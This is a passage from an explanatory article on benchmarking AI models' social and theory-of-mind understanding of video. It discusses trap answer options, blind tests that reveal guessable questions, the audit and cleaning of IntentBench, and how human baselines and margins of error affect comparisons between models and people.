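Because Detroit is a well-known game, a model might remember the plot from a walkthrough, so the researchers replaced names and other identifying words throughout the text. Connor became Agent Alpha, the company CyberLife became OmniCorp, and an android became a "synthetic agent". They left the pictures and sound unchanged, so a model could still recognise the game from those.

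Each question has six options, which puts the chance level at 16.7%. Five of the options are traps, each designed to catch a particular mistake:

| Trap | What the wrong option does |
|---|---|
| Visual | Reads a feeling into a visible gesture or expression that the story contradicts |
| Logic | Mentions an event or a cause that didn't occur in the clip |
| Interpretation | Turns a tactical move into something extreme, such as cruelty or abuse |
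| Knowledge | Applies a rule from outside the game, such as real police procedure |
| Attribution | Blames a character's personality for something the situation caused |

On the counterfactual question about the helicopter, GPT-4o chose the knowledge trap, an answer about wind from the rotor blades, which might concern a real police team but has no role in the scene. On the question about the cause of the breakdown, a common mistake was to choose the attribution trap, an answer that gave the character's temperament as the cause instead of the negotiator's refusal.

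Huang and colleagues tested eight models. Most of them did much better on intentions than on causes and alternatives:

| | Intentions | Causes (change in points) | Counterfactuals (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 86.3% (−6.9) | 88.0% (−5.2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 70.5% (−13.3) | 62.0% (−21.8) |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 55.8% (−29.3) | 50.0% (−35.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 58.9% (−23.5) | 56.0% (−26.4) |
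| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.7% | 64.2% (−15.5) | 46.0% (−33.7) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 75.7% | 38.9% (−36.7) | 42.0% (−33.7) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.0% | 37.9% (−35.1) | 36.0% (−37.0) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 60.8% | 27.4% (−33.4) | 26.0% (−34.8) |
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | 24.3% | 30.5% (+6.2) | 22.0% (−2.3) |

People scored between 85.7% and 93.2% on each of the seven kinds of question. ARC-Hunyuan-Video is the exception among the models because its score on intentions was already close to chance.

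The rows should not be read as a ranking, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4.6V-Flash received 32 still frames without sound, while the other models received the whole video with sound. Huang and colleagues therefore emphasise how each model's score changes between kinds of question, since its input stays the same. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair to the models without sound. When the researchers muted the clips for Gemini 3 Pro, its overall accuracy fell by about 6%, with the largest drops on questions about causes and emotions, so some of GPT-4o's drop may be due to the missing dialogue.

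The size of the drop also depends on which questions are used as the baseline. Intention questions were the easiest for Gemini 3 Pro. If the baseline also includes questions about behaviour and emotions, the model scores 72.8% on it and 67.6% on causes and counterfactuals together. This five-point drop isn't statistically significant, and people drop by four points. On the same comparison, GPT-4o falls from 78.3% to 53.8%. The evidence for a special weakness in causal reasoning is therefore strong for GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then, but weak for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test.

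Some of the causal questions are also as much about the game as about the characters. In one, the model must identify which earlier action gave the negotiator better dialogue options. The answer is examining two tablets in the apartment. A model could understand everyone in the scene without knowing that examining the tablets unlocks these options.

### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The table gives the best model score from each of the other studies that report scores for both models and people. Where a study splits its questions into groups with very different results, each group has its own row.

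| Test and date | Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoToM, March 2025 | Goals of a camera wearer; 3 options | Over 80% (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and open video models tested) | Nearly 90% |
| EgoToM | Beliefs and next actions; 4 options | Just over 50% (same models) | 70% and 77% |
| R3-VQA, May 2025 | 4,840 from causal chains; 5 options | GPT-4o, 83.1% (15 tested) | 90.9% |
| R3-VQA | 316 written by participants; 5 options | GPT-4o, 53.8% | 80.1% |
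| SIV-Bench, June 2025, later revised | 5,455 on web clips; 5 options | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.4% (12 tested) | Not measured |
| SIV-Bench | The 200 hardest for models | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.5% (6 tested) | 74.4% |
| MimeQA, 2025 | 806 on mime; free answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.3% (7 tested) | 86.0% |
| GroupToM-Bench, June 2026 | Individuals; any number of 4 options may be right | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.6% (11 tested) | 90.2% |
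| GroupToM-Bench | Groups; half multiple choice, half free answers | Gemini 3 Pro, 56.3% | 89.2% |
| AffToM, November 2026 | 1,922 on feelings and nested beliefs; 4 options | GPT-5.5, 68.2% with subtitles, 63.6% without (22 tested) | 88.8% on a sample of 250 |

Scores from different tests and years can't be ranked against one another. GPT-4o, which several of the studies included, scored 31.3% on MimeQA, 58.9% on SIV-Bench with subtitles and 83.1% on the R3-VQA questions from causal chains. These differences come mostly from the tests, because chance levels differ and several tests exclude questions that models found easy.

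The scores are also hard to compare because the models were released at different times. GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% on AffToM and the much older GPT-4o scored 83.1% on R3-VQA, but the AffToM questions were about what people think others feel. To find out which model is better at either task, researchers would have to give both models the same questions with the same frames, sound and subtitles.

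## Checking that a question needs the video

A model can score well on a video test without understanding the video, because the question and its answer options may reveal the answer. Testers can measure how often this happens with a blind test, in which the model answers without the image, video or audio. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the questions from VideoMME, a widely used test of general video understanding, without the videos. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2% correctly and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 53.3%, compared with 25% expected by chance. VideoMME's designers had tried to remove questions that the best models of the time could answer without the video, but newer models can answer more of the remaining questions this way.

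### How a model can answer without watching

Social questions are easy to guess when the people in the video behave as people usually do. Suppose a clip shows a woman ending a phone call at work, after which a colleague puts his hand on her shoulder. A model has to say why he does this, and the options are:

- A. He can tell that the call upset her, and he wants to comfort her.
- B. He wants to push her off her chair.
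- C. He is angry.
- D. Yes, they have met before.

Nobody needs the clip to choose A. Phone calls sometimes bring bad news, and colleagues often comfort each other but rarely push each other off chairs. A is also the longest option and the only one that mentions both a feeling and a purpose, which makes it look more carefully written. Option D answers a different question, so a model can rule it out immediately.

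Zhang and colleagues found similar clues in general video questions, along with cases in which a model answered as if it had seen a typical video. For example, a model asked what a cat is doing may answer that it is grooming itself and happen to be right.

Better distractors would make the shoulder question harder to guess. They could say that the man is congratulating the woman, telling her that a customer is waiting, or steadying himself as he reaches for a file. Comfort might still be the best guess, so a careful designer would add a second clip in which she hangs up grinning and he congratulates her. If the question and options stay the same, a model that can't see the clips can't tell which answer goes with which clip.

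*DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs in a test based on training videos for caregivers of people with dementia. Most of the videos show the same incident twice, first with a common but unhelpful response from the caregiver and then with the recommended one. Without the video, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 100% on questions about what a caregiver should do in principle, but 50%, the chance level, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately.

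### The audit of IntentBench

IntentBench still had these faults after an attempt to remove them. The developers of HumanOmniV2, a model for understanding videos of people, released it in 2025 with 2,689 questions on 633 videos. Of these, 2,356 come from Social-IQ 2.0, the set of questions on YouTube clips, and the rest are about recognising emotions or telling whether a speaker is lying. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, August 2026) reported that about 7% of the questions were broken and about 23% could be answered from the text alone.

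The second figure comes from giving the Social-IQ questions and options to four small language models and counting the questions that all four answered correctly. There were 616. If the models had guessed independently among four options, all four would have been right on about one question in 256, or nine in total.

The developers had tried to select difficult questions by testing GPT-4o without the video. However, they selected whole videos, so the easy questions about those videos were included too. With the original answer options, all four small models were right on 24.4% of the selected questions, compared with 24.2% of a random sample from Social-IQ 2.0.

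The developers also replaced easy distractors with correct answers to other questions about the same video. In the shoulder example, they might have replaced "He is angry" with "She works at the front desk". That statement may be true, but it doesn't explain the man's gesture, so a model given only the text can still rule it out. A model given the video may choose it because it matches what is on the screen.

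De Vries and colleagues isolated the 1,264 questions with at least one replaced option and tested them with and without the replacements:

| | Original options | Replaced options |
|---|---|---|
| All four text-only models correct | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with video and sound | 84.7% | 74.8% |
| HumanOmniV2, with video and sound | 88.1% | 75.9% |

The replacements made the questions slightly easier to answer without the video and considerably harder with it. These 1,264 questions include 536 of the 616 that could be answered from the text alone, so the developers had found most of the easy questions but failed to fix them.

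Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) had earlier found the same problem in Social-IQ. In *DeSIQ*, they trained T5-small, a very small language model, on the answer options without the questions or videos. It scored 100% on new questions from the first version of Social-IQ and 63% on new questions from Social-IQ 2.0, with a chance level of 25%. The right and wrong options evidently differed in style. Guo and colleagues then replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from elsewhere in the dataset, so that all the options had the style of correct answers. On Social-IQ 2.0, this reduced the score from the options alone to 28%. But T5-small scored 57% when it was also given the question, presumably because the wrong options were now answers to other questions and didn't fit this one as well.

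### The cleaned version

De Vries and colleagues ranked all the Social-IQ questions by how likely they seemed to be broken. The ranking combined simple programmed checks, an assessment by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the share of the team's own models that had answered correctly. They then read down the list until they had seen 300 sound questions in a row, by which point they had checked more than half of the questions. They removed 192. In some of these, the reference answer was "Yes" and a distractor was "Yes" followed by a reason. In one, the reference answer was "N/A (Wrong video clip)". Only 57 of the removed questions contained replacement answer options, so most of the faults came from Social-IQ 2.0 itself.

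Removing these questions produced the clean split of IntentBench-Prime, with 2,497 questions. For the hard split, the researchers also removed the questions that all four text-only models had answered, which left 1,899. They released the new version as a list of questions to exclude, so anyone with question-by-question results on IntentBench can recalculate a score without running the model again. Some researchers still use the original version. *THG-Omni* (Dang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, reported results in November 2026 on all but one of the original questions.

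The text alone still helps models a good deal on the hard split. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 46.9% with only the text, against a chance level of about 28%, which is above 25% partly because the questions about lying have only two options. De Vries and colleagues had removed a question only if all four small models answered it correctly, so a question that three of them got right stayed in. They kept this rule because removing questions that fewer models got right would have discarded some that are difficult for models with the video.

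### Training with reasoning, captions or no video

HumanOmniV2 writes a summary of the scene and a chain of reasoning before it answers. Its developers wanted this to stop the model from taking shortcuts. To test whether it helps, de Vries and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions and videos, but taught it to give only the letter of the answer:

| Test | Base model | Trained to reason first (HumanOmniV2) | Trained to answer directly |
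|---|---|---|---|
| IntentBench-Prime, hard split | 63.2% | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| WorldSense | 45.4% | 47.1% | 48.8% |
| Daily-Omni | 62.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% |

WorldSense and Daily-Omni are broader tests of video with sound. The model trained to answer directly did better on all three tests than the model trained to reason, and took 1.2 seconds per question on the hard split instead of 8.3. The result is good evidence against this way of training a seven-billion-parameter model to reason. It provides little evidence about larger models, since every version compared started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

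The researchers then varied what the model could see. One version received the video and sound, another received a written caption, and a third received only the question and options. A separate model had written the captions from the video and sound without knowing the questions. The three trained versions learned from a smaller set of social questions than in the previous comparison. Their scores on the hard split were:

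| | Question and options only | With a caption | With video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| After training | 62.0% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The model did almost as well with the caption as with the video, so on these questions it got little from the footage and soundtrack beyond what a general description could provide. This doesn't mean the questions can be answered without the footage, because the captioning model needed it to write the caption.

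The equal scores also don't mean that the footage contained nothing beyond the captions. The captioning model was also built on Qwen2.5-Omni, so both models may have overlooked the same glance or change of tone. Two versions can also get the same total while answering different questions correctly. One way to measure what was missing would be to have people answer from the captions alone. If they did much better with the video, the footage must have contained useful evidence that the captions left out.

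### How much of a score depends on the video

The simplest estimate of what the video contributes is the full score minus the blind score. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 63.2% with video and sound and 46.9% without, a difference of 16.3 points. Random guessing would give about 28%, so the full score is 35.2 points above chance. The video and sound account for 46% of that margin, and the text accounts for the rest.

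Training raised the full score from 63.2% to 69.5%. The blind score after training was 62.0%, so the full score was 7.5 points higher, which is 18% of its 41.5-point margin above chance. Training without any video raised the blind score by 15.1 points, so the improvement in the full score could have come from learning how such questions and answers are usually written rather than from understanding people better.

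The difference between the scores with and without the video is a net figure. If a model gets 47 of 100 questions right without the video and 63 with it, it may have kept all 47 and gained 16, or lost 10 and gained 26. The two trained scores also come from separate models, which may use the text differently. The difference therefore shows how much the video added to the score, but not which evidence the model used on a particular question.

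Cleaning a benchmark should widen the difference between a model's scores with and without the video. On the original IntentBench, the untrained model scored 64.6% with video and sound and 55.1% blind, a difference of 9.5 points. On the hard split, the difference was 16.3 points. Some widening was likely in any case, because the researchers had made the hard split by removing questions that other text-only models got right.

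A fairer check compares the cleaned test with a version that had the same number of questions removed at random. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this for VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms. For a model trained on similar questions, removing the 54% of questions with the most predictable answers widened the difference between scores with and without the video from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing 54% at random left it at 12.4 on average.

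### What each control can miss

A blind test must require the model to choose an answer. Brown and colleagues marked GPT-4o wrong when it declined to choose, which lowers the blind score and makes a benchmark look sounder than it is. The blind prompt for *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test on first-person video, tells the model not to reply that the answer is impossible to determine. Blind scores also vary with the question format. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0% blind and 76.5% with full input on *PsycheMME*, by Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), where most questions are multiple-choice. On the free-answer questions of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), the best model's score fell from 53.6% with full input to 6.6% blind.

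An ordinary blind test can also miss patterns that a model can learn only from seeing some of the answers, such as the predictable "there is" answers in MMToM-QA. Brown and colleagues therefore train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and test it on the rest, repeating this until every question has been tested. On VSI-Bench, this raised the blind score from 24.7% to 42.7%. One pattern was that more than half of the counting questions had the answer "2".

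The results of caption-only tests depend on who writes the caption. A poor caption makes the video seem more necessary than it is, while one that mentions a "nervous smile" already contains part of the social judgment. Testers can check whether the content of a description matters by substituting one from another video. Dang and colleagues gave their model a structured description of the people and events along with each video. The model scored 71.7% with the right description, 67.4% with one from a different video and 67.8% with none. The benefit seems to have come from the description's content, although the scores with the right and wrong descriptions came from separate runs.

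Removing one kind of input at a time shows whether a test needs sound as well as pictures. On *CineMME* (2026), a test of film understanding, the model MiMo-v2.5 scored 33.2% from the question and options alone, 44.4% with the pictures added, and 54.9% with both pictures and sound. It scored 43.3% with the pictures and an unrelated soundtrack, so adding unrelated sound didn't help. Removing one input can underestimate how much a model uses it when the other input contains the same evidence. If a man shouts that he is furious while slamming a door, removing either the sound or the picture may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model used both.

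Testers can also check whether a model needs the events in the right order. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test on tutoring videos, includes one version that puts the visual segments out of order but leaves the transcript unchanged, and another that moves each piece of transcript with its segment. In the first version, the words no longer match the pictures, which may also confuse a model, so a drop in its score isn't necessarily due to the order of events. The second version mostly avoids this problem.

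Reshuffling the options catches a model that favours a certain position, such as one that always chooses A when unsure. Zhang and colleagues rotated the options for Gemini 3.1 Pro and found 97% agreement between its answers. But reshuffling can't catch a correct option whose wording gives it away, because the wording moves with the option. The comforting answer in the shoulder example would stand out just as much if it were option C.

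An average score also doesn't show which questions can be answered without the video. Sheikholeslami and colleagues tested each of their questions on GPT-4o with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. They ran each condition five times with the options in different orders, and counted it as a success only if GPT-4o was right all five times. They had written 77.7% of the questions to require frames in the right order, but only 34.8% did, and GPT-4o could answer 49.8% with no frames. These results describe what GPT-4o needed, so another model may need more or less. The method also discards any question that GPT-4o can't answer with the full set of frames, which removes some of the hardest ones.

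OmniSocialBench labels the evidence for each question in more detail but does not include this kind of measurement. *CogniRoute* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides the questions by whether the answer depends on what is visible, what is audible, both together, or a conflict between them, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice while looking away. Other labels describe the reasoning required, such as working out a cause or recognising sarcasm, and how much of the clip a viewer needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the labels from a written record of the clip, and people checked the labels in the test set.

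The labels can help testers see whether a model has particular trouble with, for example, conflicting evidence. But a person can agree that a question depends on tone of voice without noticing that the options reveal the answer. The *DementiaCare-Bench* results show how far a question's intended evidence can differ from what a model needs to answer it, so models should also score lower on a question labelled "audible" when the sound is off.

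Shen and colleagues also trained their own model on 118,000 labelled examples. It scored 59.4% on the benchmark, while the next-best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.1%. The training and test questions came from the same public collections, including Social-IQ, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with the style of the questions. In the IntentBench audit, such familiarity alone raised the blind score by 15.1 points.

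A more serious problem is that a model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training. A high blind score can be a warning sign, but the model may instead be making good guesses about human behaviour. Developers can search their training data for the questions, although an exact search will miss paraphrases, translations and plot summaries of the films. Outsiders, who usually can't see the data, can write similar questions and check whether the model does worse on them. A lower score would suggest that the model remembered the old questions, unless the new ones are harder. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk, but it would also have prevented de Vries and colleagues from finding the faults in IntentBench.

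## Setting the human baseline

MMToM-QA consists of questions about someone searching a simulated apartment. In the original experiment by Jin and colleagues, people who watched the video and read the text scored 93.0%, and people who only read the text scored 82.5%. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists human accuracy as 93.0%, while *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 82.5%. A model that scores 88% would therefore be above the human baseline in the second paper but below it in the first.

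A human score also depends on who answers, how many people answer each question, how much time they have and how the testers combine their answers. Studies differ in these choices and often don't report them all.

### Who answers, and under what conditions

Some testers ask many people a few questions each. Jin and colleagues collected 1,800 answers from 180 people on Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, for an average of ten each. Others ask a few people to answer every question. For *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that follow live video, four annotators answered 800 questions each. A large group gives a better idea of how people in general would do. When a small group answers many questions, practice can raise its score and fatigue can lower it.

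When only a few people take a test, the human score also depends on who they are. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a Slovene test of implied meaning, gave each volunteer 50 of its 300 questions. Volunteers averaged about 85%, but on one type of question individual scores had a standard deviation of 16 points. Some of that spread must be due to chance, since 50 random questions include only a few of each type.

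People who helped write a benchmark may remember its answers. *AGORA* (2026), a test on workplace documents, did not assign annotators questions they had worked on and hid the reference answers from them. It also gave them the same text search tool the models had.

Giving people and models the same input is harder with video. A person usually watches the whole clip with sound, while some models receive a few dozen silent frames. To test whether a model understands an event as well as someone who saw it, testers should let people watch the clip normally. To compare how well people and models reason from the same evidence, they should give people the same frames and transcript as the model.

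Whether participants can replay a clip also affects the human baseline. Someone who sees the clip once may miss a half-second glance, but someone who can replay it after reading the question will know what to look for. A single viewing is closer to ordinary life, while replay is closer to the model's situation, since a model can use every frame it received while it works out the answer.

Testers rarely have people answer the whole benchmark, so they also have to choose a sample of questions. *AGORA* used a random sample of 40, chosen so that each model's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on the full test. People scored 82.5% on these questions, and the best model scored 60.0%. For SIV-Bench, people instead answered the 200 questions on which models did worst.

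*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks for much of this information, and its guidance on human baselines is not specific to those fields. It says developers should state how many people took part, give their results, and report important differences between the human and model versions of the test. If developers summarise the human results with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they should justify it. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

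### Average person or majority vote

When several people answer each question, testers can report how often the average person was right or how often the majority was right. Suppose three people answer five questions:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
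| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The average person scores 67%, and the majority vote scores 80%. On questions 2, 3 and 4, one person answers incorrectly and the other two outvote them. On question 5, Chloe answers correctly but the other two outvote her.

If each person is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 80%, this is 89.6%, and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. The gain is smaller when people make the same mistakes. On a two-option question that most people get wrong, voting makes the result worse.

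The rule for counting annotators' votes can affect a human baseline as much as the choice to use votes at all. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether decisions fit a described character, had four annotators answer 150 four-option questions. Their average score was 80.8%. At least three of the four were right on 82.0% of the questions. The score was 91.3% under a plurality rule, where the correct option only needs more votes than any other. Two correct votes are enough under that rule if the other two annotators choose different wrong options.

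A model that answers each question once should be compared with the average person. A group's vote is a fair comparison for a model that answers several times and takes a vote, or for a group of models. The group's vote also helps check the benchmark, because a question that most people get wrong may have a faulty reference answer.

A benchmark may also give models higher scores if it takes its reference answers from a majority vote rather than from a single annotator. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels for texts with those of three human coders. The models generally agreed more with the coders' majority label than with individual coders. The difference averaged 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

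### Questions that reviewers agreed on

Most of the benchmarks covered so far keep a question only if reviewers agree on its answer. This is reasonable because fair marking requires an accepted answer, but the filtering also raises the human score.

Suppose a benchmark starts with 100 draft questions. Each person has a 95% chance of choosing the reference answer on the 70 clear questions and a 60% chance on the 30 ambiguous ones, so people would average 84.5% overall. Five reviewers then answer independently, and only the questions on which all five choose the reference answer are kept. If the reviewers have the same chances as everyone else, about 54 clear questions and two ambiguous ones will remain. New participants who are equally good at reading people would average 93.6% on the remaining questions, about nine points higher.

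A model's score may not rise with the human score. If the model's mistakes come from poor vision and it gets 75% right on both the items kept and the items dropped, it will still score 75% after the selection, and the gap between it and people will grow from 9.5 points to 18.6.

A human score of 93% on a selected set therefore means that people usually agree with the reference answer on questions chosen partly because people agreed, not that they read each other correctly 93% of the time. Testers who keep the contested questions need a different comparison, such as the noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement with human data that any model could reach. On free-answer tests such as *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the human score also depends on how people's answers are graded.

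### The household experiments

Jin and colleagues tested people on 120 of the 600 MMToM-QA questions, with five answers per question in each of three conditions:

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 97.5% | 91.0% | 73.3% |
| Goals | 88.5% | 74.0% | 64.6% |
| All | 93.0% | 82.5% | 68.9% |

These are averages over individuals. With both video and text, the majority chose the reference answer on every question, so a majority vote would have scored 100%.

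Removing the video hardly changed people's scores on the short true-belief and false-belief questions, which stayed at about 96%. Accuracy fell most on questions that depend on what someone passed or where they were heading. For example, it fell from 88.9% to 68.3% on questions about a goal and future actions.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 people on 90 of the 900 questions in MuMA-ToM, where two characters may help or hinder each other. Three people answered each question after seeing both the video and the text. Their average accuracy was 93.5%, and the majority answer was correct on all but one question (98.9%). People scored 98.9% on beliefs, 94.4% on social goals and 87.1% on what one character thought the other wanted.

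The choice between the two MMToM-QA figures changes the verdict on a model. The systems below all give GPT-4o some help with the reasoning:

| System | Input | Score | Against 82.5% | Against 93.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | Video and text | 83.0% | +0.5 | −10.0 |
| PDDL-MIND | Text | 88.3% | +5.8 | −4.7 |
| PIP-ToM | Video and text | 95.0% | +12.5 | +2.0 |

Liao and colleagues, who developed PIP-ToM, mark PDDL-MIND's score as text-only, so it should be compared with the 82.5% scored by people who had only the text. Yi and colleagues, who developed PDDL-MIND, also list AutoToM next to that 82.5%, although AutoToM used the video as well. AutoToM therefore appears to match people, but it is ten points behind people who had both the text and the video.

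PDDL-MIND's overall lead over people who had only the text comes entirely from questions about goals, where it scored 85.7% and they scored 74.0%. Both scored 91.0% on questions about beliefs. People may have done worse on goals because they had to keep track of a long inventory and a sequence of movements, which is tedious for a person, while PDDL-MIND uses a program to do it.

The human baseline should still be 93.0% when the question is whether a system can replace a person watching the scene. This holds whatever input the system received, because lacking the video is part of the system's disadvantage.

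### A near tie on PsycheMME

PsycheMME, the October 2026 benchmark by Hu and colleagues, illustrates how much a single human score can leave out. It has 1,000 questions about 630 video episodes, taken from existing research collections and from YouTube vlogs and interviews. The questions cover what people feel and need, and what an observer should do about it. For example, someone struggling with a task might say, "Let me finish explaining before you help." Separate questions could ask what support this person wants, when to offer it, and what to say.

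One AI agent drafted each question with an answer, a second answered the question without seeing the first agent's answer, and a third compared the two answers. Five researchers with psychology backgrounds then reviewed each question, which stayed only if all five approved it. This is a strict version of the selection described above, so some of the human score will result from this filtering.

Five annotators each answered the same 300 questions from the benchmark. Hu and colleagues averaged the scores over eight capabilities, weighting each equally. The annotators scored 84.82% on this subset. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest of 17 models with 85.68%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 82.34%.

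The model's lead is 0.86 points, and the human score is much less certain than that. If all 1,500 answers were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 1.8 points. But five answers to one question aren't five independent pieces of evidence. If the question is easy, all five people will probably get it right, and if its reference answer is odd, all five may get it wrong. With five answers per question, the effective number of independent answers is 1,500 ÷ (1 + 4r), where r is the correlation between answers to the same question:

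| Assumption | Effective number of answers | Margin | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers independent (r = 0) | 1,500 | ±1.8 points | 83.0% to 86.7% |
| Some correlation (r = 0.3, for illustration) | 682 | ±2.7 points | 82.1% to 87.6% |
| Five answers count as one (r = 1) | 300 | ±4.1 points | 80.7% to 88.9% |

The true margin lies between the top and bottom rows. Gemini's 95% interval runs from 83.4% to 87.8%, so we can't tell from these results whether the model or the average annotator is better. These margins also don't account for the choice of annotators. The five had close scores, between 84.3% and 86.7%, but five similar people might all differ from the general public.

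On MMToM-QA, the human score of 93.0% comes from 600 answers to 120 questions, so the same calculation gives a margin of error between 2.0 and 4.6 points. PIP-ToM's two-point lead over the average person is therefore also inconclusive.

Some of the difference between the human score and Gemini's score on PsycheMME could come from which 300 questions people answered. Having people answer the other 700, or reporting Gemini's score on the 300 that people answered, would help more than collecting more answers from the same people on the same questions, which would do little to narrow the margin.

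The 300 questions can't be a simple random draw from the whole benchmark, although Hu and colleagues describe them as randomly sampled. Such a draw would have included about 96 questions on mental states and 22 on timing, but the sample has 36 and 35. Weighting the capabilities equally corrects for most of this imbalance. If they are weighted by their share of the benchmark instead, people score about 85.1% and Gemini 85.5%.

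Other details could matter more. The description of the human experiment doesn't cover time limits, whether people could replay the videos, or whether any annotator had also reviewed the questions. The models also received different inputs: Gemini got video and sound, while Claude and GPT models got up to 64 frames and a transcript. The human results are all whole numbers of correct answers, although a model could earn half a point on an open question, so people may have been marked differently or given only multiple-choice questions. Having only multiple-choice questions would have favoured them, since Gemini scored 87.8% on those and 67.3% on open questions.

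### Where people and the model differ

The averages are nearly equal because large differences in opposite directions cancel out:

| Capability | Questions people answered | People | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is doing or saying what | 47 | 91.91% | 93.82% | +1.9 |
| Mental states and their causes | 36 | 82.78% | 82.19% | −0.6 |
| What support someone needs | 31 | 80.65% | 76.29% | −4.4 |
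| When to respond | 35 | 79.43% | 66.67% | −12.8 |
| What to say | 43 | 86.98% | 82.99% | −4.0 |
| What to do | 39 | 85.13% | 93.62% | +8.5 |
| Using earlier history | 32 | 82.50% | 96.72% | +14.2 |
| Risk, consent and boundaries | 37 | 89.19% | 93.15% | +4.0 |

Gemini's biggest lead over people is on questions that come with a record of earlier events or preferences. Answering these questions correctly depends heavily on the record. On 40 of them, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.5% with the right history and 42.5% without it. A model can consult the whole record as it answers, while a person may skim it or forget a detail, so the lead may reflect memory more than social understanding.

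People did much better on when to respond. An assistant that interrupts someone in tears would fail at this, even if it knows what to say. Since people answered only 35 timing questions, the 12.8-point gap to Gemini has a margin of error of at least 12 points, or about 17 if the five answers to each question are counted as one. The gap to most other models is clearer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 66.67%, but the next-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 54.17%, about 25 points below people.

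A plurality vote among the eight proprietary models scored 57.6% on timing, slightly above their average of about 55% but well below Gemini alone. On 21 of the 72 timing questions, at least five of the eight chose the same wrong option. At least one model chose the right answer on 66 of the 72, but the plurality answer was often wrong.

The question format also changes which model looks best. On the 35 open questions about what someone needs, Claude Opus 5 gave a complete answer 69% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 29%. Gemini usually earned partial credit. Across all the open questions, Claude's answers averaged 52 words and Gemini's 16, so Claude may have had more chances to include everything in the reference answer.

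### Right answers with poor explanations

A model can pick the right moment to respond for a bad reason. In one case, Gemini chose the right strategy but justified it with something that happened in a different part of the clip. Hu and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that discounts answers with poor explanations:

score = a × c × e × l ÷ 1.44

Here a is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the model gave an informative explanation and 0 if it didn't. The other two terms, e and l, rate how well the clues in the clip support the explanation and how logical it is. Each is 1.2 for a strong explanation, 1.0 for an adequate one, 0.8 for a weak one, 0.5 for a contradictory one, and 0 if there is nothing to rate. Dividing by 1.44, which is 1.2 squared, gives a correct answer with a strong explanation a score of 1. A correct answer with an adequate explanation gets 0.69,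 so the score penalises adequate explanations as well as bad ones.

The 17 models gave 569 correct timing answers, and the explanations for 283 of them (49.74%) had weak or contradicted support, compared with 7.62% for other correct single-choice answers. Many of the correct timing answers may therefore have been guesses, or the models may have chosen them for reasons their explanations didn't reveal, since a written explanation isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

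The model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the explanations by comparing them with written descriptions of the clues instead of watching the clips, so it might mark down an explanation that mentions a real clue missing from the description. It was also one of the 17 models, so it rated its own answers. Five psychology experts agreed with 90.1% of the judge's decisions in a sample, but they saw each decision before giving their opinion, which makes agreement more likely.

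Gemini's discounted score of 80.03% has no human counterpart because nobody rated people's explanations. The gap between it and the human score of 84.82% therefore isn't evidence that people reason better. People might also judge correctly when to speak but struggle to explain why.

The blind tests have a similar gap, because Hu and colleagues didn't run them on people. Without the video and transcript, Qwen3.5-9B still scored 64.0%, and MiniCPM-V4.5, another small model, scored 57.2%, each about 12 points below its full score. We don't know how much of the human score of 84.82% depends on watching the clips. Testers could measure this with separate groups, as in the MMToM-QA experiment.

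### A test with adult norms

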